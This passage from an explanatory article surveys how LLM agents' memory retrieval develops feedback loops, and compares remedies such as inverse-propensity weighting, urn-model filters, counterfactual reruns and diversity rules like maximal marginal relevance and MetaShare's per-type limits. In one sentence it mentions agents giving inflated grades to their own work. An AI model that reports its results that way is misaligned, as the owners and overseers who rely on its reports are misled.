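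Sachdeva and colleagues compare three partial remedies. The owner can allow only choices that the old rule sometimes made, which permanently excludes B. The owner can also predict the missing results from similar cases, which works only as well as the predictions. The third remedy is to limit how often the new rule makes choices that have no data, which was particularly effective in the paper's experiments. All three can prevent a bad decision based on missing data, but only prediction could give the owner a reason to think B is better.

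Deterministic rules leave some usable variation. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) replaces the ordinary propensity with an approximate one based on what the rule chooses for very similar cases. If some bug reports match record A slightly better and others match record B slightly better, the agent uses both records on nearly the same kind of bug, so their results can be compared. This method gives no information about a record that never ranks first for any similar report.

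### Corrections designed for feedback loops

Ensign and colleagues correct the runaway effect in their policing urn model by adding a second draw. When an officer finds a crime, the model draws another ball from the urn and adds a ball for that crime only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If one of the two neighbourhoods gets 90 percent of the patrols, the model therefore discards 90 percent of the crimes found there and 10 percent of those found in the other.

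If x is option A's share of the urn, the chances that a step adds a ball for A or for B are

$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both records, so new balls arrive in the ratio of their true success rates. If record A succeeds 60 percent of the time and record B 80 percent, A's share settles at 43 percent, whatever the starting weights.

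The rule needs no access to the prediction software's internals. Ensign and colleagues used it to filter the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing system, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the filter, the predictions fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the correct split between two districts. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around that split. An agent's owner could filter credit updates in the same way without changing the retriever.

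However, the filter has three drawbacks for agents. It wastes data, discarding about four fifths of all successes when A has 90 percent of the weight. It aims for a proportional split, although a coding agent should always use the better repair. And its second draw is exact only with two options. If one record among a hundred has 10 percent of the weight and another has 1 percent, the filter keeps 90 percent of the first record's successes and 99 percent of the second's, so it barely corrects the imbalance between them. Ensign and colleagues note that their filter is a variant of weighting each discovery by the inverse of the visit rate. That weighting works with any number of records, as long as none has a propensity of zero.

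*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* applies such weights to a recommender that retrains repeatedly. The system's current estimates of people's tastes determine what it recommends next, and the resulting ratings update those estimates. Since the system has access to the estimates, it can calculate the probability of each recommendation and weight the rating by the inverse of that probability.

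The simplest version requires that the system could recommend anything to anyone at any time. Many recommenders never show a person the same item twice, so the paper also gives a version that fills the gaps with results from other times. This version makes three assumptions:

- Recommending an item doesn't affect the ratings of other items recommended at the same time.
- The effect of recommending an item doesn't change over time.
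- Every item has some chance of being recommended to every user at some point.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items. The recommender was ten times as likely to show a user one of their 100 top-ranked items as any other item. The mean squared error of the predicted ratings was 1.818 with the correction, 2.001 without it and 1.896 with the best earlier method. The correction also improved accuracy in two other simulations, but a system trained on randomly chosen items was usually more accurate.

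The correction reduced the overlap between users' recommendations in one of those simulations and increased it in the other. Training on random items also increased the overlap in the second simulation, so the feedback loop had not caused the similarity there. Similarly, corrected credit scores could make an agent's retrieval more concentrated if one record really is the best.

Agents often violate all three assumptions. Records in the same context affect each other's results, a repair can become outdated when the code changes, and some records never reach the top k. Chen and colleagues' survey of recommender bias lists propensity scores among the main remedies for several biases in data collection. For amplification by the loop, however, it lists random data and reinforcement learning.

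### What an agent's logs can support

If chance affects which records the agent retrieves, weighting is straightforward. Under proportional retrieval, the owner can calculate the propensities from the logged weights. With Thompson sampling, the owner can estimate them by repeating the random draws many times. With strict top-k retrieval, the owner can use the log only to compare similar tasks for which the agent happened to retrieve different records.

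A log can also show how unbalanced retrieval is. *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management* (2025) defines a Retrieval Bias Index. The index compares how often an agent retrieves different parts of its store with a reference that accounts for relevance but balances groups of records. Computing it requires only the log and the store, but it doesn't show whether the neglected records are useful.

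Behnam and Wang tested weighting on agent memory with known propensities, which they created by filling some of the six context places with randomly chosen memories, so the correction depended on exploration. They measured how often the estimates rated a needed memory above an unneeded one, where guessing would give 50 percent. The estimates did so 66 percent of the time with random places, and 54 percent when they instead removed random memories from the store and left retrieval unchanged. The two methods did equally well on memories that ordinary retrieval could reach, so the gain came from the random places and not from a better formula.

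The result is less useful in practice because the researchers ensured that the pool used to fill the random places contained the needed memories, and three practical rules for choosing a pool found almost none of them. The estimates also did not carry over well from one question to another. On LoCoMo, estimates made for a specific question ranked memories correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a single score per memory. The single score did worse because most of the needed memories were relevant to only about one question in thirty. This is a reason for a coding agent to keep separate credit scores for each kind of bug.

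Rerunning old tasks can replace some of the missing data. *MemCredit* (2026) defines a memory's credit as the difference in outcome between running the agent with and without that memory in an otherwise identical context. If the context contains both A and its copy A2, removing either one may change nothing, so both look useless. The paper therefore varies which other memories are present. The coding agent could do this on old bugs in a test environment, and could include B even if it had never retrieved it. Each comparison takes extra attempts, however.

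Weighting also assumes that the logged results are accurate. It can't correct the inflated grades an agent gives its own work, because that requires outside evidence. Nor can it remove copied errors from the store, though selective addition helps keep them out.

### Retrieving different strategies together

Instead of correcting the scores, an owner can stop similar records from filling the context. Maximal marginal relevance, which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced in 1998, picks records one at a time. Each pick is the record i with the highest value of

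$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(i,q) - (1-\lambda)\max_{j \in S}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

Here q is the task, S is the set of records already picked, and λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. With λ = 1, this is ordinary similarity search.

In the timeout example, the agent's second pick depends on which vectors it uses to compare records with each other. Suppose k is 2, λ is 0.7, and the agent has already picked A2. If all vectors represent bug reports, A is about as similar to A2 as it is to the new task (0.96), because A2's report is almost identical to the new one. For the same reason, B's similarity is about 0.80 in both cases. A then scores 0.38 and B scores 0.32, so the agent picks another copy of the same repair. If the agent instead compares records with each other by their repairs, with invented similarities to A2 of 0.95 for A and 0.30 for B, then A scores 0.39 and B scores 0.47, and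 the agent reads both strategies.

A stricter method limits the number of records per strategy. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that improves an agent by repeatedly changing its code and prompts. The memory stores each change with its effect on the agent's score and assigns it to one of six types, such as prompt engineering or tool creation. The system fills five places with successful changes, first taking at most one of each type and then filling any remaining places by score. It also filters out near-duplicates and shows up to five of the worst failures as warnings.

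MetaShare had higher median scores than DGM-Hyperagents, an earlier self-improvement system, in all five domains tested. For example, it scored 0.79 compared with 0.71 on predicting whether papers would be accepted, and 0.55 compared with 0.45 on assessing financial audit risk. MetaShare also reached its best agent in 1.7 to 2.9 times fewer rounds. Each result is based on five runs, many of the confidence intervals overlap, and in three domains the DGM-Hyperagents figures come from an earlier paper.

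These gains can't be credited to the limit per type, because Bhutani and colleagues kept it and the duplicate filter on in every version with a memory. They did test an auditor, a language model that names missing types of change every ten rounds. On the validation set for paper acceptance, accuracy was 0.72 with neither the memory nor the auditor, 0.78 with the memory alone, and 0.83 with both. Like Fork Discovery in APEX, the auditor may help by suggesting something the agent has not tried.

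Diversity rules change which records enter the model's context but don't correct biased credit scores. If the agent must retrieve one record of each strategy, B enters the context even with a credit of 0. But if the store also holds a worse record of closing connections that happened to succeed on its first trial, the agent retrieves that record instead of B. If the rule is later removed, the old ranking returns.

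Even when B reaches the context, its credit may not become more accurate, because records retrieved together share one reward. *When to Forget* simulated a very useful record and a nearly useless one that always appeared together, and after 10,000 episodes both scored about 0.49. Their scores separated clearly only when the useful record appeared without the other in about 30 percent of episodes. The coding agent could log which repair it used. It could also sometimes leave out A or B at random, but that would again be exploration.
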